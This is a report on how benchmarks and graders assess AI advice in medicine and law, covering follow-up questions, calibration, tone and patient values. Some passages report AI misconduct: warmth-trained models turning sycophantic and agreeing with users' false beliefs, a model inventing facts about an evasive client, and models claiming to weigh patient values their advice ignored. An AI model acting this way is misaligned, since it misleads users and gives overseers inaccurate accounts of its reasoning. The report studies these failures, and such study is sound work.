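The same grader looked for specific errors in each piece of reasoning and found them in only 8.8%. The most common were stopping the search at the first plausible explanation ("search satisficing"), accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly ("premature closure") and keeping a first impression despite contrary evidence ("anchoring"). But the researchers left incomplete testing off the list of errors because they measured it separately, so the low figure doesn't mean that models usually asked for enough tests.

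### Incomplete facts without a chance to ask

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 published cases, revealing each case in stages. The models first received the patient's history and symptoms and had to list the diagnoses that might explain them. They later chose tests, made a final diagnosis and planned treatment. Every model received the next set of facts regardless of its answers, so the study tests how models cope with missing information more than whether they ask for it.

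Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all of the models made the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. But their failure rates often exceeded 80% when they listed possible diagnoses early in a case.

The 80% failure rate is less alarming than it sounds because the scoring was strict. Medical students matched each answer to a set of multiple-choice options, and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no wrong ones. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it would fail about 80% of the time. On the study's more lenient accuracy measure, the early lists scored about 21 percentage points below the final diagnoses. That is still a large gap, although listing several possibilities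 may be harder than naming one, even with the same facts.

Rao and colleagues think that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. If so, models would also be worse at asking questions, because an adviser who is already sure of the diagnosis sees no reason to ask. The study did not test this directly, but its questions about which tests to order come closest, and the models also did worse on those than on final diagnoses. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the models could do.

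### Grading the advice that follows the questions

A grader can find out whether a question helped if the conversation continues. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 461 Chinese and American court cases. Legal experts wrote two versions of the facts in each case, one as the client believes them and one based on the court's findings. A model plays the client and answers from the first version. The model being tested can take up to ten turns with the client before it writes a legal memo. Other models then grade both the questions and the memo against experts' criteria and the court's version of the facts.

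GPT-5.5 did best, asking 58% of the questions the experts had listed and scoring 56% for the memo's legal reasoning, which covers how it treated the facts and whether it resolved the legal issues. Asking the listed questions did not guarantee a good memo. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked 43% of them, the fourth-highest share among the 26 models, but came 16th for legal reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked only 36% and came fifth.

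In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions. Its memo covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in it. But it scored zero on resolving the legal issues, because it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether a contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus at all. It would still have earned full marks on a criterion such as "asks relevant follow-up questions."

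Zhang and colleagues also ran each case with four types of client. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative clients. With one evasive client, Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with its own assumptions, including that a photo was identifiable and that an online report was fabricated. Tests that use only cooperative clients would therefore make models look better at consultations than they are.

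Grading the memo gives a model credit for a good question the experts never listed, if the answer improves the advice. That removes one of the main objections to criteria for questions. But the memo still needs grading, and Zhang and colleagues use another 3,348 criteria for that. The clients are also simulated, and the simulated patients in the Oxford study did not behave much like real people.

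Luck also affects scores based on results. In the pregnancy example, a doctor who prescribes drug A without asking gets the same result as the doctor who asks first in four cases out of five, so a test with few cases could easily miss the difference. DLawBench changes the client's manner between runs but keeps the facts the same. Developers could instead vary the answer to the decisive question between runs of each case, then weight the results by how likely each answer is. The doctor who never asks would then average −2, and the one who asks would average 9.2, minus a penalty for the time the question takes.

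## Calibrated uncertainty

Even an adviser who asks every useful question often has to answer without being sure, and she should then tell the client how sure she is. Graders can easily use a rubric to check whether she mentions her certainty at all, for example by *hedging*, which means using cautious words such as "possibly" or "in most cases". Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches how often she is right, and it is much harder to check because it can only be judged over a series of statements. If a doctor calls a diagnosis 70% likely and it proves wrong, she may still be perfectly calibrated, since three in ten such diagnoses should prove wrong.

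### Two advisers and ten cases

Suppose two lawyers assess the same ten claims, six of which later succeed. One gives every claim a 90% chance of success and the other gives every claim 60%. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

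**First lawyer: (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = .33**

**Second lawyer: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = .24**

All twenty opinions meet the criterion "expresses uncertainty", so that criterion can't distinguish the two lawyers. Comparing their opinions case by case could be worse, even once the outcomes are known. The 90% forecast is closer to the outcome in each of the six successful claims, so someone who picked the better forecast in each case would choose the overconfident lawyer six times out of ten. The second lawyer gets the better Brier score because it penalises confident mistakes heavily (0.81 for each failed claim, against 0.36).

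The second lawyer is calibrated but not very useful, since she tells every client the same thing. A third lawyer might give five of the claims an 80% chance, of which four succeed, and the other five a 40% chance, of which two succeed. She is just as well calibrated, but her Brier score is .20 because she also separates strong claims from weak ones.

Ten cases are too few to detect small errors in calibration. If each claim had a 90% chance, six or fewer would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the first lawyer is very probably overconfident. But if each had a 70% chance, six or fewer would succeed 35% of the time, so ten cases aren't enough to tell whether a lawyer who says 70% is overconfident.

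Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities for hundreds of cases with known outcomes, so neither a criterion nor an expert can do it from a single answer. But an expert can judge from one answer whether its confidence fits the evidence presented. If a reply told the woman with the aching jaw that she almost certainly had a strained joint, a doctor would object regardless of what later tests showed, because jaw pain when climbing stairs may come from the heart. The criterion "does not rule out a heart problem" would catch the same fault, but only if the rubric writer foresaw it.

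### Hedging in the right place

HealthBench labels the uncertainty in a conversation, so a rubric based on those labels can penalize needless caution as well as false certainty. If a fact is missing, the model should hedge and ask for it. If the medical evidence is divided, the model should say so, and if nothing is uncertain, it should answer plainly.

According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of the cases in the benchmark's hedging group, the lowest rate among its seven groups of criteria, compared with 30.0% for seeking context. Physicians can probably tell more easily whether a reply hedges than whether it asks the right question. But two physicians who agree that a reply hedges may still disagree about whether the diagnosis is 60% or 90% likely.

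The strength of a hedge can matter as much as its presence. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether three language models preserved the uncertainty in clinical documents when working with the text. A doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" knows that the evidence is weak and the patient may need more tests, while one who reads "pneumonia" may go straight to treatment. The paper's benchmark contains 1,200 documents, with 9,184 expressions of uncertainty marked at five levels. The models often kept the original expressions less than half the time and had trouble distinguishing neighbouring levels. A summary that changed "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" would still meet the criterion "mentions pneumonia". The benchmark checks whether the model preserves the original doctor's confidence, but that doctor may have been wrong.

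### How far a new fact should move a judgment

The *script concordance test*, used in medical schools, grades how much a new fact changes a candidate's confidence. The candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then a new fact, and marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how the fact affects the proposal. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that the test is meant for ambiguous situations and that the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts.

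Suppose a candidate is considering pneumonia in an elderly man with a cough, then learns that he has no fever. A panel of ten doctors answers the same question as the candidate. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning*, which used a panel of ten eye specialists, scores each answer by dividing the number of panellists who chose it by the number who chose the most popular answer.

| Effect on the diagnosis | Panellists | Credit |
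|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1, less likely | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0, no change | 3 | 0.6 |
| +1, more likely | 1 | 0.2 |
| +2, much more likely | 0 | 0 |

A candidate who treats the missing fever as nearly decisive scores only 0.2, although she moved in the same direction as most of the panel. The rule also allows for disagreement, since a candidate who agrees with the three doctors who thought the missing fever changed nothing still gets more than half the credit.

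If new doctors gave the five answers in the same proportions as the panel, they would average only 0.72 on this item. Examiners therefore need to compare a candidate's score with experienced doctors' scores rather than read it as a percentage on an ordinary exam.

According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of examinations in German-speaking countries, earlier research found that scores on the test rise with training and predict performance in oral examinations. One weakness is that the test uses expert opinion as its standard. *Pain Management in Older Adults* acknowledges this about its own test, which based its scoring key on the answers of 13 geriatricians. The test measures whether a candidate's confidence changes in the same way as the experts' confidence, and the experts may be poorly calibrated themselves. If most of a panel overreacts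 to a missing fever, a candidate who reacts correctly loses points.

The five-point scale also causes trouble because one doctor's "less likely" may be another's "much less likely". The DACH review reports that this can lead panels to misjudge items, and that Lineberry and colleagues recommend three points instead. A three-point scale would reduce that confusion but hide some of the difference between a modest reaction and an excessive one. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, add that researchers have proposed rival scoring methods, which reflect different views of what the test measures. A teacher may also find it hard to give a student useful feedback, as *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* notes, since telling a student that five of the ten experts chose −1 explains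 little.

### Language models on the test

PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, in which McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models. The questions came from ten sets covering several specialties and countries. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training).

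| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Some models matched or beat the students on several question sets, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The models chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognize when a new fact should not change their answer. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

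This kind of overconfidence is hard to see in one answer, because a single +2 may be a reasonable response to a striking fact. Only the pattern over hundreds of questions shows that a model uses +2 too often.

PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also found that o1-preview, which was trained this way, did worse than GPT-4o. But o3, which also reasons step by step, scored highest in the final study, so the results don't show that such training is harmful in general. All these models are also now old.

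A newer study, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), had a different result for irrelevant facts. It tracked models' estimates of patients' risk as new findings about the patients' breathing arrived. Neutral information produced no change in the estimates across 4,545 updates, and redundant information left them exactly the same in 97% of updates. Both results may be right. A plainly neutral sentence is easy to ignore, but a script concordance question presents a new fact as something that might matter, which may lead a model to treat it as relevant.

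Another fault of the models in the newer study was that strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved their estimates more than strong evidence of improvement. This held even after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to move. With subtle evidence, signs of improvement had slightly more effect. A doctor may have good reason to act sooner on bad news than on good news, because missing a decline can kill the patient. But that caution should affect only the recommendation, because if it also raises the stated risk, the patient can't tell how likely the danger is.

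### Degrees of confidence in legal opinions

American tax lawyers use standard terms to state their confidence in a position. A formal opinion may say that the position "more likely than not" succeeds, "should" succeed or "will" succeed. Treasury regulations define "more likely than not" as a chance greater than 50%. "Should" expresses clearly more confidence, and "will" comes close to certainty. Practitioners often put "should" at roughly 70% to 80% and "will" at 90% or more, but those figures are conventions. Each level describes the position's chance of succeeding on its merits if the tax authority challenges it, so a lawyer may not express more confidence because an audit is unlikely.

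A rubric can easily check whether a tax memo uses a confidence term such as "should", but it takes a tax lawyer to judge whether the term is right. Court outcomes are a poor guide, even over many opinions, because most positions never reach a court and those that do are probably more doubtful than average. A lawyer whose clients won only half the court cases over her "should" opinions might still be well calibrated across all her opinions.

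A single level of confidence can also combine doubt about the law with doubt about the facts. In the case of the engineer's bonus, a lawyer might be unsure whether a court would treat a retention bonus as part of the ordinary course of business. She might also not know whether the disclosure schedule lists the bonus. She can check the schedule by opening the file, but the doubt about the law may remain until a court decides.

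Suppose a tax position has an 80% chance of succeeding if a payment was for work that was done, and no chance otherwise. If the lawyer is 65% sure that the work was done, the overall chance is 0.80 × 0.65, or 52%. An opinion that assumes the work was done can say the position "should" succeed, even though it is barely more likely than not to do so. A good adviser would state the assumption and ask for the time sheets. The criterion "states the factual assumptions" helps, but a memo can meet it with a long standard list in which the one doubtful assumption is easy to miss.

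### Model graders and a minority view

Graders can also be falsely certain. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models give the same 15 exam answers marks out of ten. Each grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model solution and the candidate's answer.

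Three examiners disagreed over how to grade answers to a question about whether a company was bound by a director's dealings with outsiders. Three answers reached the right conclusion but did not name the section of the Thai code that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The model solution treated that section as decisive. The grading regulation gives a correct conclusion 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but does not specify how to treat this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

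Of the 26 models, 22 had an average score in or near the majority's range on these answers, and none consistently reproduced the stricter reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues defined this range generously, counting any average of at least 5. Sixteen models had published averages between 6 and 8. Three others averaged between the majority's scores and the stricter ones, but one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so by giving each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, not a middle score.

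GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came closest to the strict examiner, giving two of the three answers 1 and 0.5 points but the third 5.5. Across all 15 answers, its scores had a correlation of only .22 with the examiner's, so a developer could not simply use it to represent the minority view.

The three models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely reached an agreement of .77 on all 15 answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The examiners reached .36. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were .79 and .73, so most of the models' apparent advantage came from agreeing where the examiners did not. Nagl points out that the examiners disagreed about the same answers, not about a candidate's alternative route to a solution. The study therefore doesn't show that models mark down unusual legal arguments.

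It also can't show how common the strict reading is among Thai examiners, since only one of three held it. If a third of qualified graders shared that reading, a group of 26 independent graders would almost certainly include some who did. If only 5% shared it, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of the 26 did. The models are also not independent, since they probably learned from much of the same text.

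Still, the way developers choose model graders can remove a minority view. They often pick the model that agrees best with a panel's average, and here two of the three examiners set that average. A model that shared the strict reading would look like a poor grader. High agreement among the remaining models could then make a disputed grade look settled.

The examination board could amend the regulation to cover the omission, or it could report both readings. Under the script concordance rule, a grader who agreed with the two lenient examiners would earn full credit, and one who agreed with the strict examiner would earn half. Developers who tested model graders this way would no longer treat the minority view as an error. However, they would need far more than three examiners to know how much credit it deserves.

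## Tone, patient values and client goals

An adviser who knows how sure she is of her advice still has to word it for the person hearing it. Her recommendation may also depend on that person, because two people with the same tumour can reasonably want different things. Tone is the smaller problem for a grader, because a colleague can reword a clumsy letter in minutes. A recommendation that ignores what the patient wants is bad advice even if the doctor words it kindly.

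### Bad news and stock phrases

Many doctors learn to break bad news with SPIKES, a method named after its six steps. The doctor chooses a private setting, then asks what the patient already understands (perception) and how much she wants to know (invitation). Next, the doctor gives the facts in small pieces and plain words (knowledge), responds to the patient's emotions, and agrees on a plan with her (strategy and summary).

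Two of these steps are questions, and the response to emotions depends on how the patient reacts, so a single written reply can't complete them all. A rubric could have one criterion per step, but a reply that asked "How much would you like to know?" and gave the prognosis in the next sentence would meet two criteria while defeating the purpose of the question.

Lawyers have a similar task, since Rule 2.1 of the American model rules on lawyers' conduct requires candid advice. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) applies the rule to bad news such as the sentence a criminal defendant probably faces. According to the comment on the rule, which Washington Courts publishes with the state's version, a lawyer tries to keep the client's spirits up and can word the advice as gently as honesty allows, but shouldn't hold back candid advice because the client will dislike it.

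Suppose a frightened man is about to plead guilty to an assault. His lawyer could begin a letter in either of these ways:

> I understand how stressful this must be for you. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years, and the court will consider all relevant factors.

> You will probably go to prison, most likely for about a year. That won't happen before the hearing on 9 March, and we can do work before then that may shorten the sentence. Please call me today if you want to talk it through.

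The first letter meets the criterion "shows empathy" with a sentence that could appear in a letter to any client. The second doesn't mention his feelings, so a strict grader might give it no credit, although it addresses the worry that is probably keeping him awake. A narrower criterion, such as "says what will happen next and when", would give the second letter credit, but it would also give credit to a letter that stated the date coldly.

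High scores for communication are hard to interpret. *InclusionMed* (2026), which tests models on several medical benchmarks, broke down the results on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 queries from clinicians, graded with rubrics written by physicians. The ten models that ranked highest overall all scored better on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. Models may be better at communicating than at making clinical decisions, or the communication criteria may be easier to meet.

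### Whose rating of tone should count

A patient knows better than any doctor whether a reply frightened or confused her, so doctors' preferences are an imperfect substitute for the patient's own. The physicians in *ClinAlign* often disagreed with the original users about which answer was better. But the physicians were choosing between whole answers, so the results don't show how much of the disagreement was about tone.

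But a patient often can't tell whether a comforting reply is true. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether training chatbots to be warmer can make them less accurate. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 under the title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers had the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. The style included empathy, validating language, informal wording and words such as "we", most of which a checklist could easily count. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each one with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

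| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All four question sets, with nothing added | 7.4 |
| Medical exam questions only | 8.6 |
| All four sets, user expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| All four sets, user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| All four sets, user says they are sad | 11.9 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for ordinary questions. Still, the warm models did worst with sad users, the people for whom a developer would most want a warm reply.

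Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold version of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so training on new conversations probably did not cause the warm models' additional errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they had not generally become less capable. Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

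This doesn't mean that kindness has to reduce accuracy, since the five models are old and good doctors manage both. But a patient's rating of how a reply felt needs a separate check of whether the reply was right. If a benchmark adds the two scores together, a comforting but wrong reply can still outscore a blunt but correct one.

### Two treatments and a voice

In *Speech and survival* (1981), McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker studied a treatment decision that depends on the patient's preferences. The patient has a cancer that has immobilized the vocal cords but not spread beyond them. Patients whose larynx was removed lost normal speech, but about 60% survived for three years. Radiation left patients with normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30% to 40% survived that long. McNeil and colleagues interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 business managers, all healthy, and estimated that about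 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

A simplified calculation shows what that choice depends on. Let a year of life with normal speech be worth 1 to a patient and a year without it be worth *v*. If three-year survival stands in for length of life, and 35% of patients survive after radiation, then surgery is worth 0.60*v* and radiation is worth 0.35. Surgery is the better choice if

***v* > 0.35 ÷ 0.60 = 0.58**

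A doctor who knows the survival figures still needs the patient to supply *v*. A rubric with the criterion "recommends surgery" is right for patients who put *v* above 0.58 and wrong for everyone else. Its author has chosen a trade-off for all of them, probably without noticing. Treatment has changed since 1981, but while new survival figures would move the threshold, the right choice would still depend on *v*.

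In a letter in reply, *Speech and Survival*, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that the volunteers did not have cancer and that people may feel differently once they are ill. A later study, *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, asked patients and found that 20% would accept a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. This matches the figure for the volunteers, but the question was not quite the same, so the match may be a coincidence. The more useful finding is that 46% of the health care providers thought their patients would make that trade.

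Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, call this kind of error a preference misdiagnosis. They cite a study in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but the actual figure was 59%. Doctors overestimated both the wish to keep the breast and the wish to live longer, so telling them to favour more treatment, or less, would not solve the problem.

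Mulley and colleagues call the error silent because usually nobody notices it. They describe two women who have breast surgery. Linda, 58, turns out not to have had cancer. Someone had mixed up the biopsy results, and the hospital opens an inquiry. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer, and she accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead because she expected to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan realizes she would have made the same choice. Nobody investigates her case, because by the usual medical standards nothing went wrong.

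### Decisions that belong to the patient or client

The law treats some of these choices as the patient's. In the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the patient was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician did not mention this risk, although the patient had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician believed that serious injury was unlikely, and that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulder got stuck, and he was deprived of oxygen and has cerebral palsy.

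The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. Other factors include the effect on the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives are.

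A criterion such as "mentions every risk above 1%" is therefore a poor guide to what a patient needs to hear. In Montgomery's case it would have covered the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, but not the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm (about 0.2% when this happens to a diabetic mother's baby) or the even smaller risk of cerebral palsy or death. Lowering the threshold would add more risks than anyone can absorb, and the court said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information.

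American legal ethics rules divide decisions between lawyer and client in a comparable way. The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) quotes Rule 1.2, under which a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the work and whether to settle, and must consult the client about the means. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. Rule 2.1 lets the lawyer discuss moral, economic and social considerations as well as the law, and the comment on Washington's version says that advice in narrow legal terms may be of little value to a client.

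Under a comment on Minnesota's version of Rule 1.2, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the client decides the purposes of the lawyer's work, but only within the limits set by law and the lawyer's professional obligations. Advice to hide documents from a court is bad even if the client wants to hide them. Similarly, the patient in *Montgomery* could choose between reasonable treatments, but doctors still judge which treatments are reasonable.

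### Good advice that loses points

Suppose Susan asks for a recommendation before her operation. She says that she dreads surgery and expects her heart to fail before the cancer kills her. Her type of tumour usually responds to hormone tablets. Two replies give her the same facts and differ only in what they recommend.

| Criterion | Points | Recommends surgery | Recommends tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
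| Recommends removing the tumour | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains that tablets may stop controlling the cancer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains the added risk of surgery with heart failure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Arranges follow-up | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Score** | **20** | **1.00** | **0.60** |

The second reply loses 40% of the points even though it fits Susan better. Replacing the first criterion with "recommends tablets" would correct the score in her case, but it would penalize the right advice to a woman of the same age and health who can't bear the thought of leaving a tumour in her body.

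In a legal case, the fixed recommendation may seem to follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a nurse has sued her former employer for wrongful dismissal and receives an offer of $60,000. Her lawyer thinks she has a 70% chance of winning $150,000 at trial. The trial would cost her $20,000 whether she wins or loses.

**0.70 × $150,000 − $20,000 = $85,000**

The nurse is behind on her mortgage, the trial is 18 months away, and she has a three in ten chance of ending up $20,000 poorer. She tells her lawyer she wants it to be over. Advice to accept the offer would suit her, but it would fail the criterion "advises the client to reject the offer", which a rubric writer might reasonably include.

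Another nurse with the same claim might want a public finding that she did nothing wrong. If the employer offered her $100,000 on condition that she never discussed the case, accepting would make financial sense, but she might still be right to refuse. In both cases the lawyer should tell the client what her claim is probably worth, so she knows what she is giving up. The rubric could include this estimate as a criterion and leave the decision to the client.

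### Experts with priorities of their own

A holistic grader doesn't have to follow a fixed recommendation, so she can read that Susan dreads surgery and prefer the reply that recommends tablets. But she may also prefer the reply that matches what she would want herself. Mulley and colleagues warn doctors against asking "What would I do in this situation?", and a grader comparing two recommendations can easily ask the same question.

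In *Montgomery*, two expert witnesses for the health board considered the obstetrician's advice acceptable, and one of them shared her view that warning women of the risk would make most of them ask for a caesarean. If they had graded that advice as a whole, they would presumably have passed it. The Supreme Court said that leaving such questions to professional opinion could mean approving differences in practice that come only from doctors' "divergent attitudes" to the respect they owe their patients.

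Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured how much doctors differ. They gave 25 American physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or discharge him. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Their overall agreement was .24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

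The cases stated what the patient or the family wanted, so the physicians differed about how much those wishes should count against other things, such as preventing harm. Chandak and colleagues chose hard cases, so doctors will agree more often in ordinary practice. But on cases like these, a pairwise comparison by one physician partly reflects that physician's priorities, and a majority vote reflects the priorities of whoever was on the panel.

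Chandak and colleagues also estimated those priorities. They labelled each option by whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or doesn't affect (0) four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. The model for someone's choices is

**log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of weight × (label for option 1 − label for option 2)**

Someone who keeps choosing the option that is better for autonomy, even when it is worse in other ways, gets a high weight for autonomy. With the weights rescaled to add up to 100%, the physicians as a group had an autonomy weight of 43.7%. Four of the 12 language models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, had autonomy weights between 6% and 13%, although most of the other models were within the range of individual physicians.

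These percentages are approximate. When other physicians relabelled the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The relabelling had less effect on the finding that models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were furthest from the physicians.

The models were also far more consistent than a group of physicians. Each model answered every case ten times, and in 82% of cases a typical model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of the ten runs. The typical model was no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. The study tested models as advisers, not graders, but a model grader with fixed priorities could apply the same trade-off to thousands of answers, and its consistency would look like reliability.

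### Acknowledging values without following them

Advice that respects a patient's values should sometimes change when the values change. In a further test with three models, Chandak and colleagues rewrote the sentences in each case that expressed values. Rerunning the original cases changed 3% of recommendations, rewording the sentences without changing their meaning changed fewer than 9%, and reversing their meaning changed 23%. The models clearly responded to the values, but it is hard to say whether 23% is enough, because nobody established how many recommendations should have changed. In some cases the medical reasons may outweigh the patient's wishes either way.

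In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added patient statements to two cases based on real care notes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each statement took one side of one of six issues, such as tolerance of risk, cost, or quality versus length of life. For example, one patient says that quality of life matters more than length. Four models made a recommendation for each version of the cases and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

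| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

In all 96 trials that included a statement of the patient's values, the models reported taking those values into account. They would probably have earned full marks almost every time on a criterion such as "acknowledges the patient's values", even when their advice barely changed or changed in the wrong direction. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' explanations also covered an average of 86% of the values at stake on the two sides before the models settled on one option.

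The choice of model may have mattered more than what the patient said. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's rating was 1.5 points higher than Claude's and Gemini's, and no model's rating moved that far on average when the patient stated one. But the models rated themselves, so a 3 from one model may mean the same as a 2 from another.

Basu calls the changes modest, at 3% to 7% of the largest possible change. But the paper defines the largest possible change as 4 points, so the correct range is 13% to 27%. A small average change isn't necessarily a fault. Statements about risk and quality of life moved the ratings by more than a point. Statements about how much say the patient wanted in decisions hardly moved them, and there is no obvious reason why these statements should. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever he values. The study is best read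 as a pilot, since it used only two cases and ran each version once.

Basu also used the heart case to test six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better. Having it list the patient's values before reasoning made its recommendations slightly less responsive. Having it score each treatment against those values, or state its own default priorities, raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, a difference of one statement out of eight that could easily be chance.

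### Criteria that depend on what the patient wants

One remedy is a conditional criterion, such as "if the patient prefers to avoid surgery, recommends tablets". This would give Susan's better reply the higher score. To check that a model adapts its advice to the patient's values, developers could run each case twice with opposite values and give credit only if the advice is right both times. A model that recommended surgery to everyone would be right half the time but get no credit, because it would give the wrong advice once in every pair.

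Conditional criteria work well when the patient's wishes are clear and point one way, but often they don't. A man with cancer of the larynx may say that he would hate to lose his voice and also that he wants to see his grandchildren grow up. The rubric's author then has to decide whether the man's *v* is above or below 0.58, and so is again making the trade-off for him. The author could instead accept either recommendation, provided the reply explains how it follows from what the man said.

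If the patient hasn't said what she wants, the rubric can give points for asking, since her answer may change the advice. But "What matters most to you?" can become a stock phrase as easily as "I'm sorry to hear that", and some patients can't answer well until they know more. Mulley and colleagues cite research in which 40% fewer men with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they knew it could affect their sex lives. In a British trial, women with abnormal menstrual bleeding received an interview about their preferences and a decision aid, which sets out the options and their effects. The share who had surgery fell from 48% to 38%.

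Mulley and colleagues therefore want doctors to explain that there is a choice, describe the options while watching how the patient reacts, and only then help her decide. They also insist that a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one. A reply that lists every option and says only that the choice depends on the patient's values would meet criteria for balance and respect without helping Susan decide. A better criterion would require the reply to state her apparent priorities, recommend the option that fits them, and invite her to correct any misunderstanding.

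### Patients and clients as graders

Susan could also grade the advice herself, since she knows what she values and no rubric writer would have to guess. But she accepted her doctor's advice at the time and regretted it only after talking to her friend, so she might well have graded it highly that day.

A patient may also be content because she has misunderstood. In an American study that Mulley and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of patients having a planned procedure to open narrowed heart arteries believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. Those patients could have rated their doctors highly for advice that left them with a false belief. Legal clients can make the same mistake, for instance by preferring the lawyer who promises to win.

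Patients and professionals could instead grade different things. Clinicians would first check that the facts are right and that every recommended option is defensible. Informed patients would then choose between the answers that passed. Patients could also help write the criteria on which risks an answer should mention, because under *Montgomery* that question is not for doctors alone to decide.

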